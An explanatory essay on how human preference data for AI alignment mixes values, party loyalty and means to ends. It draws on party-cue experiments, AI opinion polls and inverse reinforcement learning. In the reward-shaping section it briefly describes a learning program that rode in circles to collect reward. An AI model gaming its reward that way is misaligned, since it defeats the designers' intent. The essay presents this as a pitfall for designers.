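# Separating values from ideological and instrumental preferences when asking people what they want from AI

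## What is the difference between a value, a group loyalty and a means to an end?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave in the ways people want, and much of the work depends on asking people. Companies that build chatbots pay workers to compare answers, invite the public to judge how their systems should behave, and use some of the results in training. Researchers disagree about what those results measure. A person may rank one chatbot answer above another because of something she cares about, loyalty to a political side, or a guess about what the answer will lead to, and researchers can't tell which from the ranking alone.

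Three people might choose the survey answer "AI should refuse to discuss abortion" for different reasons. The first volunteers on a crisis line and wants a frightened teenager to talk to a human being instead. The second is a loyal party supporter. Politicians he trusts have said that chatbots should not discuss abortion, and he has not thought about it further. The third is a lawyer for the company that makes the chatbot and expects wrong advice about abortion law to lead to lawsuits.

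All three people favor refusal, but a developer who knows their reasons can make a better decision than one who only counts their answers. The volunteer would probably dislike a flat refusal once she saw one, because it leaves the girl alone. She might prefer a gentle reply with a helpline number. The lawyer's worry applies to tax advice and drug doses as much as to abortion, and a statute protecting the company would remove it. The party supporter's answer doesn't help the developer decide how to handle questions about drug doses, and it might change if his party changed its position.

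### How people's comparisons shape an AI system

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further to behave as they want. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, usually paid workers, rank several outputs for the same request. Developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores outputs, and adjust it so that it tends to give higher scores to the outputs people ranked higher. Then they train the language model to produce outputs that score well. A newer variant skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Both are forms of preference-based alignment, which means training on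 data about which outputs or outcomes people prefer. In both, the data normally include the ranking but not the reason for it.

Collecting such rankings is one kind of elicitation, which is any procedure for finding out what people want, such as a survey, an interview, a vote or a comparison task. In a 2025 exercise, for example, OpenAI asked participants to rank four possible replies to each of a set of prompts, then compared their rankings with those that its own written rules for model behaviour would produce. The results of elicitation can become part of an alignment target, the data or rules that determine what developers train a system towards. Klingefjord and colleagues add the condition that developers must be able to turn the target into an objective function, a quantity that training can increase or decrease. A set of rankings meets this condition, as does a written list of principles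 if another language model uses it to judge outputs.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a developer who has someone's rankings but not the reasons behind them is unlikely to work out how those preferences extend to new options in ways the person would endorse. An experiment at the AI company Anthropic gives a small demonstration of how reasons affect what a language model learns from preferences. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, took chat transcripts expressing tastes in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, and wrote two explanations of those tastes, one appealing to affordability and the other to a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of a model on documents discussing the affordability explanation and another on documents discussing the American one, then trained both on the same cheese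 transcripts. On questions about art, transport and fashion, the copy with the affordability explanation consistently chose cheaper things. The copy with the American explanation gave more pro-America answers on economic and cultural politics.

So the same rankings can support quite different behaviour elsewhere, and a stated reason can determine which behaviour follows. But the researchers wrote the reasons themselves, and getting a true reason from a person is harder. For its CoVal dataset, OpenAI collected criteria for each prompt to record why participants might prefer one reply to another, and warned that criteria from a crowd can be incomplete or ambiguous. They can also be partisan, since loyalty may influence the reasons people give as easily as their rankings.

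### Preferences, means and values

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, without the reason for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the concept "thin" and point out that even this ranking can mean several things: a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. The lawyer in the example judges refusals prudent but may not like them.

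His preference is instrumental, meaning that he wants something because of what he expects it to bring about. Such preferences depend on beliefs about cause and effect, so new facts can overturn them without changing the person's aims. If he learned that refusals attract more lawsuits than answers do, he would change his vote.

A value is something a person cares about for itself and uses in choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Their example is a person choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. She wants a place that is open and that allows the intimacy she values in the friendship. Both are criteria, but she does not honour or cherish opening hours, which matter because a closed restaurant would spoil the evening. Only intimacy counts as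 a value on this definition, because it is part of what she wants the evening to be.

Defining values as criteria is useful because a criterion describes what to look for in an actual choice, so a developer can check a chatbot's reply against it. A word like "honesty" can hide disagreement. When trying to be honest, one person attends to the strength of the evidence and another to whether a phrase could mislead the listener.

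However, the definition is looser than Taylor's own idea. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces how Taylor separates weak evaluation from strong evaluation, which sorts desires into higher and lower, noble and base. Someone at the beach who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry simply because he feels like it evaluates weakly. If he sees a child drowning and drops the ice cream, he evaluates strongly, because he regards saving a life as more worthy than enjoying a dessert and would think less of himself if he did not. He wants the vanilla flavour for no further end, yet Taylor would not class that taste with the things a person strongly values, so "not merely instrumental" is too broad a test by itself. Klingefjord and colleagues mostly fix this in their commentary by requiring that a criterion contain something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish". The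 words "cares about" add the same requirement to the definition of a value given above.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between means and ends is a bit vague, and they decline to defend it. The American philosopher John Dewey held that an end in one situation is a means in another, so nobody can draw up a fixed list of ends. For example, a restaurant owner who kept his kitchen going all through a war may value being open for its own sake. Dewey's point is a good reason not to sort things into ends and means once and for all, but an interviewer doesn't need to do that. She can ask what role a criterion plays for this person in this choice. The word "merely" also allows a criterion to be both a means and an end. The crisis-line volunteer may want callers to feel calm both because calm people decide better and for its own sake.

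### Wanting something for itself, and its having worth in itself

People often use "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental", but Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996) argues that the two words belong to different distinctions. The distinction between ends and means is about whether we value a thing for its own sake or for the sake of something else. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness is about whether a thing's worth comes from the thing itself or from an outside source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives examples of things that people can value for their own sake even though their worth comes from outside them. One, from Korsgaard, is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, whose goodness depends on the part it plays in people's lives. Another is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation,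 which a collector might treasure for itself although all its importance comes from what Lincoln did with it.

An interviewer who asks whether a volunteer cares about comfort for its own sake is asking about the volunteer, and doesn't have to settle whether comfort has worth independent of anyone's caring. But what a person values for its own sake need not be good. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, mentions the miser who foolishly values money for its own sake, when money is only good for what it buys. So finding out what someone values does not show that an AI system ought to act on it.

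Langton also finds a gap in Korsgaard's scheme that bears directly on loyalty. Rudolph, for example, values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He values it neither for its own sake (as an end) nor as a means, since he would not value another object in the same way just because it reminded him of his wife equally well.

The party supporter's view of chatbots can be like the ring. He may expect no benefit from it and have no interest in chatbots, but still hold it because his side does. Group loyalty is therefore a separate source of preferences, and an interviewer would miss it if she sorted every answer into ends and means. He may deeply value his side, as Rudolph values his marriage, without caring about this particular policy.

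### Two meanings of "ideological"

An ideological preference is one that a person holds or voices because it is their political or social side's position. Someone may repeat that position on a survey without believing it.

Klingefjord and colleagues instead call a statement ideological if it "aims at justifying one social order or political arrangement over another". This definition depends on the statement's content, regardless of how the speaker came to the view. Elsewhere in the paper, they come closer to judging a view by its source. In a note on protecting the process against well-meaning ideological participants, they describe people "deferring to a rhetorical slogan they picked up" on an issue they have hardly considered.

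A view can be ideological in content without being ideological in source, and vice versa. A woman might spend ten years caring for patients without insurance and conclude from it that the state should pay for health care. Her view is ideological in content because it defends a political arrangement, but it is not ideological in source if she would hold it whatever her party said. A man may want chatbots to use a certain style of greeting purely because people on his side have taken it up. His preference is ideological in source but not in content, since the greeting justifies no social order. The test for source is whether the person holds the view *because* their side does. Sincerity alone doesn't settle this, because people can sincerely believe what they absorbed from their side.

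Removing ideological content would discard the nurse's conviction along with the borrowed slogans. A method that removed only what came from an ideological source would keep the conviction, but it would require looking beyond the words people use. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values", either of which may signal tribal membership or be shorthand for a worked-out position on community safety or child welfare.

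One person's answers can also come from more than one of these sources. Social psychologists reached a similar view long before AI researchers did. Herek (1986) compared instrumental attitudes with symbolic ones and tried to revive a "functional" approach from the 1950s, which explains attitudes by what they do for the people who hold them. Franc and Brkljačić (2005), in *Self-report measure of attitude functions*, worked on scales for three such functions: instrumental, value-expressive and social-adjustive (roughly, fitting in with others). These match means, values and loyalty only loosely, since fitting in can itself be a means to an easier life. But the situational approach that Franc and Brkljačić describe applies well here, because it holds that an attitude towards the same object may serve different functions in different circumstances. The volunteer, for example, might answer from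 compassion when she is alone and from party loyalty at a rally.

### How the problem reached AI research

In an influential early paper on this problem, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asked what an AI system should align with. He distinguished six candidates that people tend to confuse: a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and values. He thought revealed preferences were a poor guide because people want things that harm them and have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. People who have had little also tend to want little, so a system that served their preferences would help keep them deprived.

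Gabriel favoured aligning AI with values, but he defined them differently from the way Klingefjord and colleagues later did. He described values roughly as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad", and about what ought to be promoted. In practice, he added, a system would have to align with people's beliefs about value. Klingefjord and colleagues objected that this definition was too vague to use. They define values psychologically, as the criteria people use when they choose, so an interviewer can ask for them. But a criterion may be sincere and still bad, whereas Gabriel's definition concerned what is actually good.

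The 2024 paper divided the task into eliciting values, reconciling them into an alignment target, and training a model on that target. For the first two steps it offered Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people and participants then compare the resulting values. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper by Edelman, Klingefjord, Lowe, Gabriel and others, criticizes preferences for bundling values together with impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure. In its example, when someone puts career ahead of relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from her own ambition or from pressure by the people around her.

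## How much do people take their preferences from their political side?

Researchers have often tested whether real people behave like our invented party supporter, who wants chatbots to avoid abortion because his politicians do. They usually give two groups the same proposal and tell only one group which party supports it, which is called a party cue. People are assigned to the groups at random, so the groups should be alike in other ways, and a large difference between their answers suggests that the cue caused it. Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, write that "perhaps hundreds" of survey experiments have shown that cues influence opinions on policy. It is less clear how strong the influence is, or why people follow the cue.

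### Cohen's welfare experiments

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported some very large effects in *Party Over Policy* (2003), from four studies of US undergraduates. For the first study, he recruited 48 liberals and 31 conservatives who had said earlier in the term that they felt strongly about welfare. He told them he was studying memory for current events and gave each a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal.

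Some participants read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and day care, and two years of college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month, covered only part of the family's medical insurance and ended permanently after eighteen months. No existing programme was more generous than the first or stricter than the second. Cohen also varied which party supported the plan. In half the reports, 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported it, and in the other half those figures were reversed. Each report also quoted one politician from each party.

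Participants rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. These differences of more than two points are very large, because ratings from people who had read the same report typically varied by only about one point. Once participants knew where the parties stood, liberals were no more likely than conservatives to prefer the generous plan.

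The content did have one effect Cohen had not predicted. Participants tended to rate a plan higher when it was not what the party backing it would normally want, such as a generous plan from Republicans. They had apparently noticed the mismatch, but most still followed their own party.

The first study lacked a group that read the plan without any mention of parties, so Cohen added one in the other three. The table gives the average ratings.

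| Participants | Proposal | No party named | Party positions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 liberals (study 2) | Generous welfare | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans in favour) |
| 54 liberals (study 2) | Harsh welfare | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats in favour) |
| 28 conservatives (study 3) | Generous welfare | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans in favour) |
| 28 conservatives (study 3) | Harsh welfare | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats in favour) |
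| 49 liberals (study 4) | Job training | 4.97 | 3.67 (Democrats against) |

Without a party cue, people chose the welfare plan that fit their ideology. When the cue showed their party backing the other plan, liberals preferred the harsh plan and conservatives the generous one. Liberals who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as those who said they knew little. The conservatives in study 3 saw both plans side by side, so they could easily tell which was more generous. People who saw the cue don't seem to have skimmed the report for a party name, since they reported reading as carefully as the others and remembered about as many details.

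In study 4, Cohen looked at how the cue changed people's reasoning. He gave liberal students a report describing a job-training programme for people on welfare and asked them to write an editorial about it, which they believed would help to inform public policy. 76% wrote in favour when the report did not mention parties, but 71% wrote against when it stated that Democrats opposed the programme. The two groups also imagined the programme differently. It was described as mostly harsh, for example as one that would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor", by 54% of those who saw the cue and 16% of those who did not.

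The values in the editorials changed too. Liberals who saw no party cue balanced personal responsibility against direct help for the poor, while those who saw the cue put more weight on direct help. Asking people for their reasons may therefore not get past party loyalty. An interviewer who asked these students why they opposed the programme would probably have heard about compassion for the poor. The students may well have felt that compassion, but the party cue had helped determine which of their values they applied to the programme.

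Participants mostly denied that their party had influenced them. In the first study, they said their opinion was based mostly on their own philosophy of government (5.88 out of 7) and the details of the proposal (5.71), and less on the views of the typical Democrat or Republican (3.25). They thought other people were influenced more. In study 4, they rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.43 for themselves, 5.24 for the average Democrat at their university and 5.61 for the average Republican.

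Cohen concluded that people had little if any awareness of the effect, but his figures suggest they may have had slight awareness. In each of four comparisons, people who had seen the parties' positions rated their party's influence about half a point higher than people who had not. None of the differences was statistically significant, but they were consistent and the groups were small. Even if they were slightly aware, people greatly underestimated the influence, so asking them directly whether they are following their party is a poor test.

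Cohen's results don't show how strongly party cues influence the general public. He chose students with strong political commitments and told them that the parties were almost completely opposed. Because the reports gave both parties' positions, he couldn't tell whether people were moving towards their own party or away from the other one. He also accepted that people might resist the cue if a policy were extreme enough, as liberals might if Democrats proposed to abolish all welfare.

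### When the policy matters more

The political scientist John Bullock found a weaker role for parties in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). In two experiments on health-care policy, he varied both the content of the policy and the positions that the parties' politicians took on it. When people had even a modest amount of information about the policy, its content affected their attitudes at least as much as the politicians' positions did.

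Information alone cannot explain why Bullock and Cohen got different results. Cohen's participants knew the monthly payments and time limits, and most remembered them accurately. His use of committed partisans and near-unanimous party votes may explain more of the difference. The topic may also matter, since a cue can influence opinions on one policy much more than on another.

Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used Donald Trump's real positions instead of invented party votes. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues during his presidential campaign, so the researchers could truthfully attach his name to either side. They asked a control group of Americans for their opinions without mentioning him, told a second group his liberal positions, and told a third his conservative ones. In a question quoted in their university's summary, BYU's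 *Does political party trump ideology*, they told people that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and asked whether they did too.

Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who called themselves conservative were among the most likely to accept Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative. If Republicans supported him because of conservative principles, his liberal statements should not have made them more liberal. Barber and Pope concluded that it is doubtful whether people who call themselves conservative really are, and they judged group loyalty a stronger influence on opinion than ideological principle.

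People who knew little about politics were also especially likely to follow Trump, whereas Cohen found that knowledge made no difference. This may be because Cohen gave everyone a detailed report, while a one-sentence question leaves people to rely on what they already know. A one-sentence question is also more like an ordinary poll than Cohen's reports are. But Trump is an unusually prominent leader, and some of the people who followed him may have been loyal to him more than to the Republican Party.

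Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested a long-standing theory about why party cues matter a lot in some settings and little in others. The theory is that people use these cues as mental shortcuts when they lack information or are unwilling to think hard, so giving them information should reduce the cues' influence, and getting them to think harder might too. In two large experiments with American adults, information about the policy reduced the influence of party cues, but harder thinking by itself did not. Asking people to think carefully before they answer a survey about AI therefore probably won't remove party influence. Explaining what the proposal would do is more promising.

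How much people follow their party also depends on the issue. In research described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), party cues had less influence on a policy with an obvious ideological direction than on one whose direction was unclear. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* describes an experiment in which people were surveyed twice. Cues moved them less on issues they considered important, particularly when the cue went against their party's usual ideology. So people don't take all their political preferences from their side. They are most likely to follow it on unfamiliar questions they don't care much about, which include many questions about how a chatbot should behave.

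### Why people follow their party

People can give their party's answer for quite different reasons. One is to use the party as a shortcut to a choice that fits their own values. A voter who cares about poor families but has never studied taxation may trust politicians who have shared her concerns in the past. Her answer then partly reflects her values, but only if the party has judged the policy well. She should be willing to change it if she learns that the party was wrong.

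In research described by LSE, Democrats were willing to follow their party to either side of a choice between sales taxes and income taxes until the researchers explained that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. In three survey experiments reported in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party less when they read that it had adopted its position because of lobbying by interest groups and campaign donors. That is a sensible reaction from someone who uses the party's position as a shortcut, since a position adopted to please donors is a poor guide to what the party's voters care about.

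People may also conform because they want to belong. *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* describes research that treats party membership as a group identity, one that forms early in life and often passes from parents to children. On this account, people feel distress when they disagree with a group they are attached to, and they can relieve it by agreeing. A person who starts out wanting to agree with her party may end up sincerely believing that it is right.

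It is hard to distinguish this from using the party's position as a shortcut to what fits one's own values. Cohen's liberals may have trusted the Democrats' judgement or wanted to agree with them, and they would have given the same answers either way. Cohen emphasized trust, arguing that people expect others in their party to share their moral outlook and so take the party's position as evidence of what a policy stands for. Barber and Pope's results are harder to explain as a shortcut, because most conservatives presumably know that a higher minimum wage is a liberal policy, so they don't need Trump's help to work out whether it fits their principles.

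Giving people information about a policy should help tell the two apart, since someone who only wanted a shortcut will rely less on her party once she understands it. But the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), an account of Tappin and McKay's experiments, points out that some people may use policy details to work out what their group is likely to think. A Democrat who reads that a tax falls mainly on the poor may oppose it because she cares about the poor, or because she infers that Democrats oppose it.

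Finally, people may voice a party line that they don't believe. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by paying people for correct answers to factual questions on which partisans often disagree. Republicans, for instance, are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton. A small payment should make little difference to people who really believe their answers, but it reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people who had given a partisan answer were apparently unsure of the truth.

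In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked people about economic conditions, which people tend to describe more favourably when their own party holds the presidency. Offering money for accurate answers cut the difference between the parties by roughly half. The two papers suggest that much of the apparent disagreement about facts is people expressing support for their side, although some disagreement remains even when they have a reason to be accurate.

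These percentages can't safely be applied to preferences. Researchers can pay people for correctly saying whether the deficit rose, but they have no answer key for whether a chatbot should discuss abortion. People may also feel freer to exaggerate about a fact that doesn't affect them than about a policy that does. Cohen checked sincerity differently in a small follow-up study, asking 29 liberals to seal their answers in unmarked envelopes so that he couldn't connect them with their names. Their support for the generous plan still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it. Anonymity removes the pressure to impress the researcher, but people can still use an anonymous answer to express support for their side.

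A developer should treat the same answer differently depending on which of these reasons is behind it. If a woman is using her party as a shortcut, the developer can explain the policy and ask again. If she is only showing support for her party, her answer may not describe what she wants. If she has come to share her party's view because she wants to belong, the problem is harder, because she sincerely holds the view and may also value her loyalty.

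### Does party also shape people's values?

*Party Identification and Core Political Values* (Goren, 2005) gives reason to doubt that asking about values instead of policies avoids party influence. The study used interviews with the same Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996 about their party and four principles: equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. If people choose a party because of their values, their values in one interview should help predict changes in their party by the next. If they learn their values from their party, their party in one interview should help predict changes in their values by the next.

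Goren found that people's party loyalties were more stable than their support for any of the four principles. Party also helped to predict later changes in support for equal opportunity, limited government and moral tolerance, but none of the principles helped to predict later changes in party. So at least some of what people report as their basic political values seems to come from their party.

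Goren could not assign people to parties at random, so something else might have influenced both their loyalties and their principles. Cohen's experiment provides some evidence that party influences principles, since a party cue changed which values students appealed to in their editorials, but it doesn't show that the cue changed the values themselves.

The kind of value matters too. Goren's survey asked about broad principles, and a person's view of limited government is already close to a view about which political arrangement is best. The crisis-line volunteer's concern that a frightened caller should not be left alone is much more specific. Such specific values may depend less on party, but Goren's results don't show whether they do.

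### Party gaps in opinion about AI

Party cues could easily influence opinions about AI, because many AI policies are new and the parties' positions are still developing. But their influence probably depends on the question. Cohen expected cues to have little effect when the group is irrelevant to the decision, as with a political party's views on kitchenware. Someone comparing two chatbot answers about soup is unlikely to think of her party, but she is more likely to if the answers are about abortion, even if nobody mentions a politician.

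Recent polls show that the relationship between party and opinion about AI can change quickly. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021. Their figure had fallen by nine percentage points since 2023, while the Democrats' had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%.

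By May 2026, Republicans had become more positive about AI than Democrats on some questions. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Democrats were also more likely to expect AI to harm their careers and wages (40% to 32%). OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the difference had since grown to twelve points.

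Supporters of different parties could have different views of AI even if no politician had ever mentioned it, so a party gap alone does not prove that people are following party cues. Some people choose a party because of values they already hold, and those values may also shape their views of AI. Supporters of different parties may also have different jobs, have different experiences of technology, or trust different institutions.

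Changes over time provide slightly better evidence, because people's basic values probably don't change much in two years. The presidency changed parties in January 2025, and Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may have reassured some Republicans. But over those years people also saw more capable AI systems and heard AI executives predict job losses, so they had new information to react to as well as new party positions.

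Age can explain only a small part of the eight-point gap between the parties over careers and wages. Axios also mentions that younger voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs. In the same poll, however, 42% of Gen Z, 39% of Generation X, 37% of baby boomers and 33% of millennials expected AI to hurt the jobs and pay of people like themselves. Since the age groups differ by at most nine points, a somewhat younger Democratic Party would produce only a small gap.

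The reputation scores don't fit simple cue-following either. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans' and Democrats' scores for Anthropic differed by only one point, though Republicans should have rated it much lower if they had simply followed their leaders. But many respondents may not have known about the dispute.

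Some questions about AI partly measure trust in governments. In a separate Pew survey from March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. The same people were judging regulation of the same technology, so their answers probably reflect whom they trust more than what rules they want. A Democrat might want strict rules but distrust the Trump administration to write them.

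General views about government can also produce a party gap, even when people aren't following a party line on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that, in surveys from 2022 and 2023, Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic officials of regulation to make AI systems safe and fair, checks for bias in hiring systems, and rules for AI in parole and sentencing decisions. In the same period, Pew found that Republicans among the public were more concerned about AI than Democrats were. Officials and the public are different groups, but the two findings make sense together if Republicans worry about AI and also dislike government regulation.

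Researchers sometimes infer more from differences between parties' supporters than the evidence allows. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked about 1,800 people in each of Germany and the United States in March 2024 how important four features were in choosing an AI service: accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting an aspirational view of society. Supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats tended to rate all four more highly than other people did. The researchers saw this as consistent with people taking cues from their party, because the ratings matched what the parties' leaders had said.

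People may instead support those parties because they already wanted more protection from harmful content. As Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge, the survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show which came first. Women also rated safety about half a point higher than men on a seven-point scale, which the researchers attributed to women's greater exposure to online harm. If shared experience can produce a gap between men and women, it may also contribute to a gap between parties.

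Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others, and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. They set up the model so that political orientation could influence views of AI but not the reverse, so the result shows that the two are connected but not which influences the other.

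In other surveys, political orientation predicts very little. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right did not predict their support for regulating AI or their choices between pairs of hypothetical proposals. On average, people preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation, by 12 percentage points, and this preference was stronger among those who saw AI as risky.

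This is good evidence that many people can judge AI policy without dividing along ideological lines. But left and right are not the same as party loyalty, and their meaning varies between countries, so combining results from seven countries could hide a divide within one of them. Lundgren and Tallberg also attached no party names to the proposals, whose features they varied randomly. Their participants were therefore in a similar position to Cohen's students who read about welfare without a party cue and also judged the policy by its content.

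None of these surveys randomly assigned party cues on AI policy, which would be the most direct way to measure their influence. A researcher could describe a rule requiring companies to test AI systems before release, then tell some people that Democrats support it, tell others that Republicans do, and not mention the parties to the rest. If Democrats and Republicans disagreed only when told which party supported the rule, the gap would come from the cue. If they also disagreed without being told, the researcher would still have to find out whether they had different values or had already heard their party's position.

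## Why can choices alone not show the reason behind a preference?

An experiment that randomly attaches party names to a proposal changes one possible reason for people's answers without changing the others. A simple model of choice shows why researchers need such a change and why they cannot get the same information by collecting more answers to the same question.

### A choice as the sum of three parts

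Suppose that how much a person wants an option x is the sum of three numbers:

U(x) = v(x) + m(x, world) + g(x)

Here v(x) is how well option x fits her values, and m(x, world) is how useful she expects it to be for her other ends, given how the world currently works. g(x) is the effect of loyalty to her side, which is positive if her side supports x and negative if it opposes x. Real motives probably don't add up so neatly, which makes the researcher's job harder in practice. But even in this simplified case, the researcher can't recover the three parts from choices alone.

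People don't choose with perfect consistency, so the model needs a rule that turns the difference between two totals into a probability. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry rule, which developers also use to train reward models:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(x) − U(y))))

The person picks x half the time when the totals are equal, 73% of the time when x is ahead by 1, and 95% of the time when x is ahead by 3.

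The party supporter described earlier wants chatbots to refuse to discuss abortion (policy x) rather than reply gently with a helpline number (policy y). By his own values he slightly prefers the helpline, so the value gap between x and y is −0.5. Neither policy is useful to him for anything else. His party supports refusal, which adds 2, so the total gap is 1.5 and he chooses refusal 82% of the time. If he had never heard his party's position, the gap would be −0.5 and he would choose refusal 38% of the time. If his party supported the helpline instead, the gap would be −2.5 and he would choose refusal 8% of the time.

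A researcher who sees only the 82% can calculate the total gap, which is the natural logarithm of 0.82/0.18, or about 1.5. But she has one equation with three unknowns. A value gap of 1.5 with no loyalty would fit the figure as well as an expected benefit of 1.5. Asking the same question a thousand more times would give her a more precise estimate of the total, but wouldn't show what it consists of.

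Removing the cue gives her a second equation. The gap is 1.5 with the cue and −0.5 without it, so loyalty contributes 2. With a hundred choices in each condition, her estimate would typically be off by about a third of a point. She can check the result by reversing the cue. The gap should fall by another 2 if his party's support for y affects him as strongly as its support for x did.

The percentages also depend on how consistently he picks what he wants more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a more general version of the rule that represents this consistency with a number, β. When β is zero, he chooses at random, and as it grows he comes closer to always picking the option he prefers. The rule above sets β to 1. A researcher who doesn't know β can't tell from the choices alone whether someone has a mild preference and chooses consistently or has a strong preference and chooses less consistently.

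### Two people who automate their email

Removing the cue leaves a gap of −0.5, which could still reflect any mixture of values and expected usefulness. To separate the two, a researcher has to change what the option leads to.

Two people are deciding whether to let an AI system handle their email. An engineer wants her email automated for its own sake, because she enjoys seeing machines do work that suits them. A father wants his automated to free an hour a day for his children. Automation is ahead by 1.5 on value for the engineer and by 1.5 on usefulness for the father, and both choose it 82% of the time.

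Then their employer fills the free hour with extra work. The engineer's preference doesn't change, since she never wanted automation for the hour. The father loses his benefit and becomes indifferent to automation. If the extra work is worse than the email was, he will usually prefer to answer the email himself again.

The table gives the chance that each person picks x, where x is the refusal policy for the party supporter and automation for the other two.

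| Person | What makes up the gap of 1.5 | Today | Party cue removed | Party cue reversed | Benefit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporter | value −0.5, loyalty +2 | 82% | 38% | 8% | 82% |
| Engineer | value +1.5 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Father | usefulness +1.5 | 82% | 82% | 82% | 50% |

A developer who has only the "today" column would treat all three people alike. An assistant built on that column would keep automating the father's email even after the hour was gone.

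### Different rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a version of this problem for decades. They describe a task as a set of states, such as "email waiting" or "hour free", and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy collects the most total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe someone's behaviour and infer a reward function that would explain it.

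Immediate reward corresponds roughly to wanting something for itself, and reward expected later corresponds to wanting it as a means. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating the two the fundamental challenge of the field. Loyalty is part of the immediate reward, so the results below help to separate means from ends but isolate loyalty only if the states include which party supports what.

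Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the classic result on which extra rewards a designer can add to a task, to help a program learn, without changing which policy is best. Careless additions can teach the program the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in slides with the same title, describes an earlier program that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

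The solution is to give each state a number Φ(s), its "potential", and to make the extra reward for a step from state s to state s′ equal to the change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, riding in a full circle now earns nothing extra, because the gains and losses cancel. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best with and without this extra reward. It changes the total reward someone can expect after each action in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the order of the actions doesn't change.

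That is convenient for a designer, but it makes a reward hard to infer from behaviour, because every choice of potentials gives a different reward function that explains the same actions.

Some of these alternatives are harmless. The father's true reward is 1.5 for the hour with his children. A researcher could instead add 1.5 when the hour becomes free, subtract 1.5 when he starts to use it, and add 1.5 if he spends it with his children. The total is still 1.5 for an hour with them and zero for an hour of work. An assistant that used these figures would make the right choice even after the employer took the hour away.

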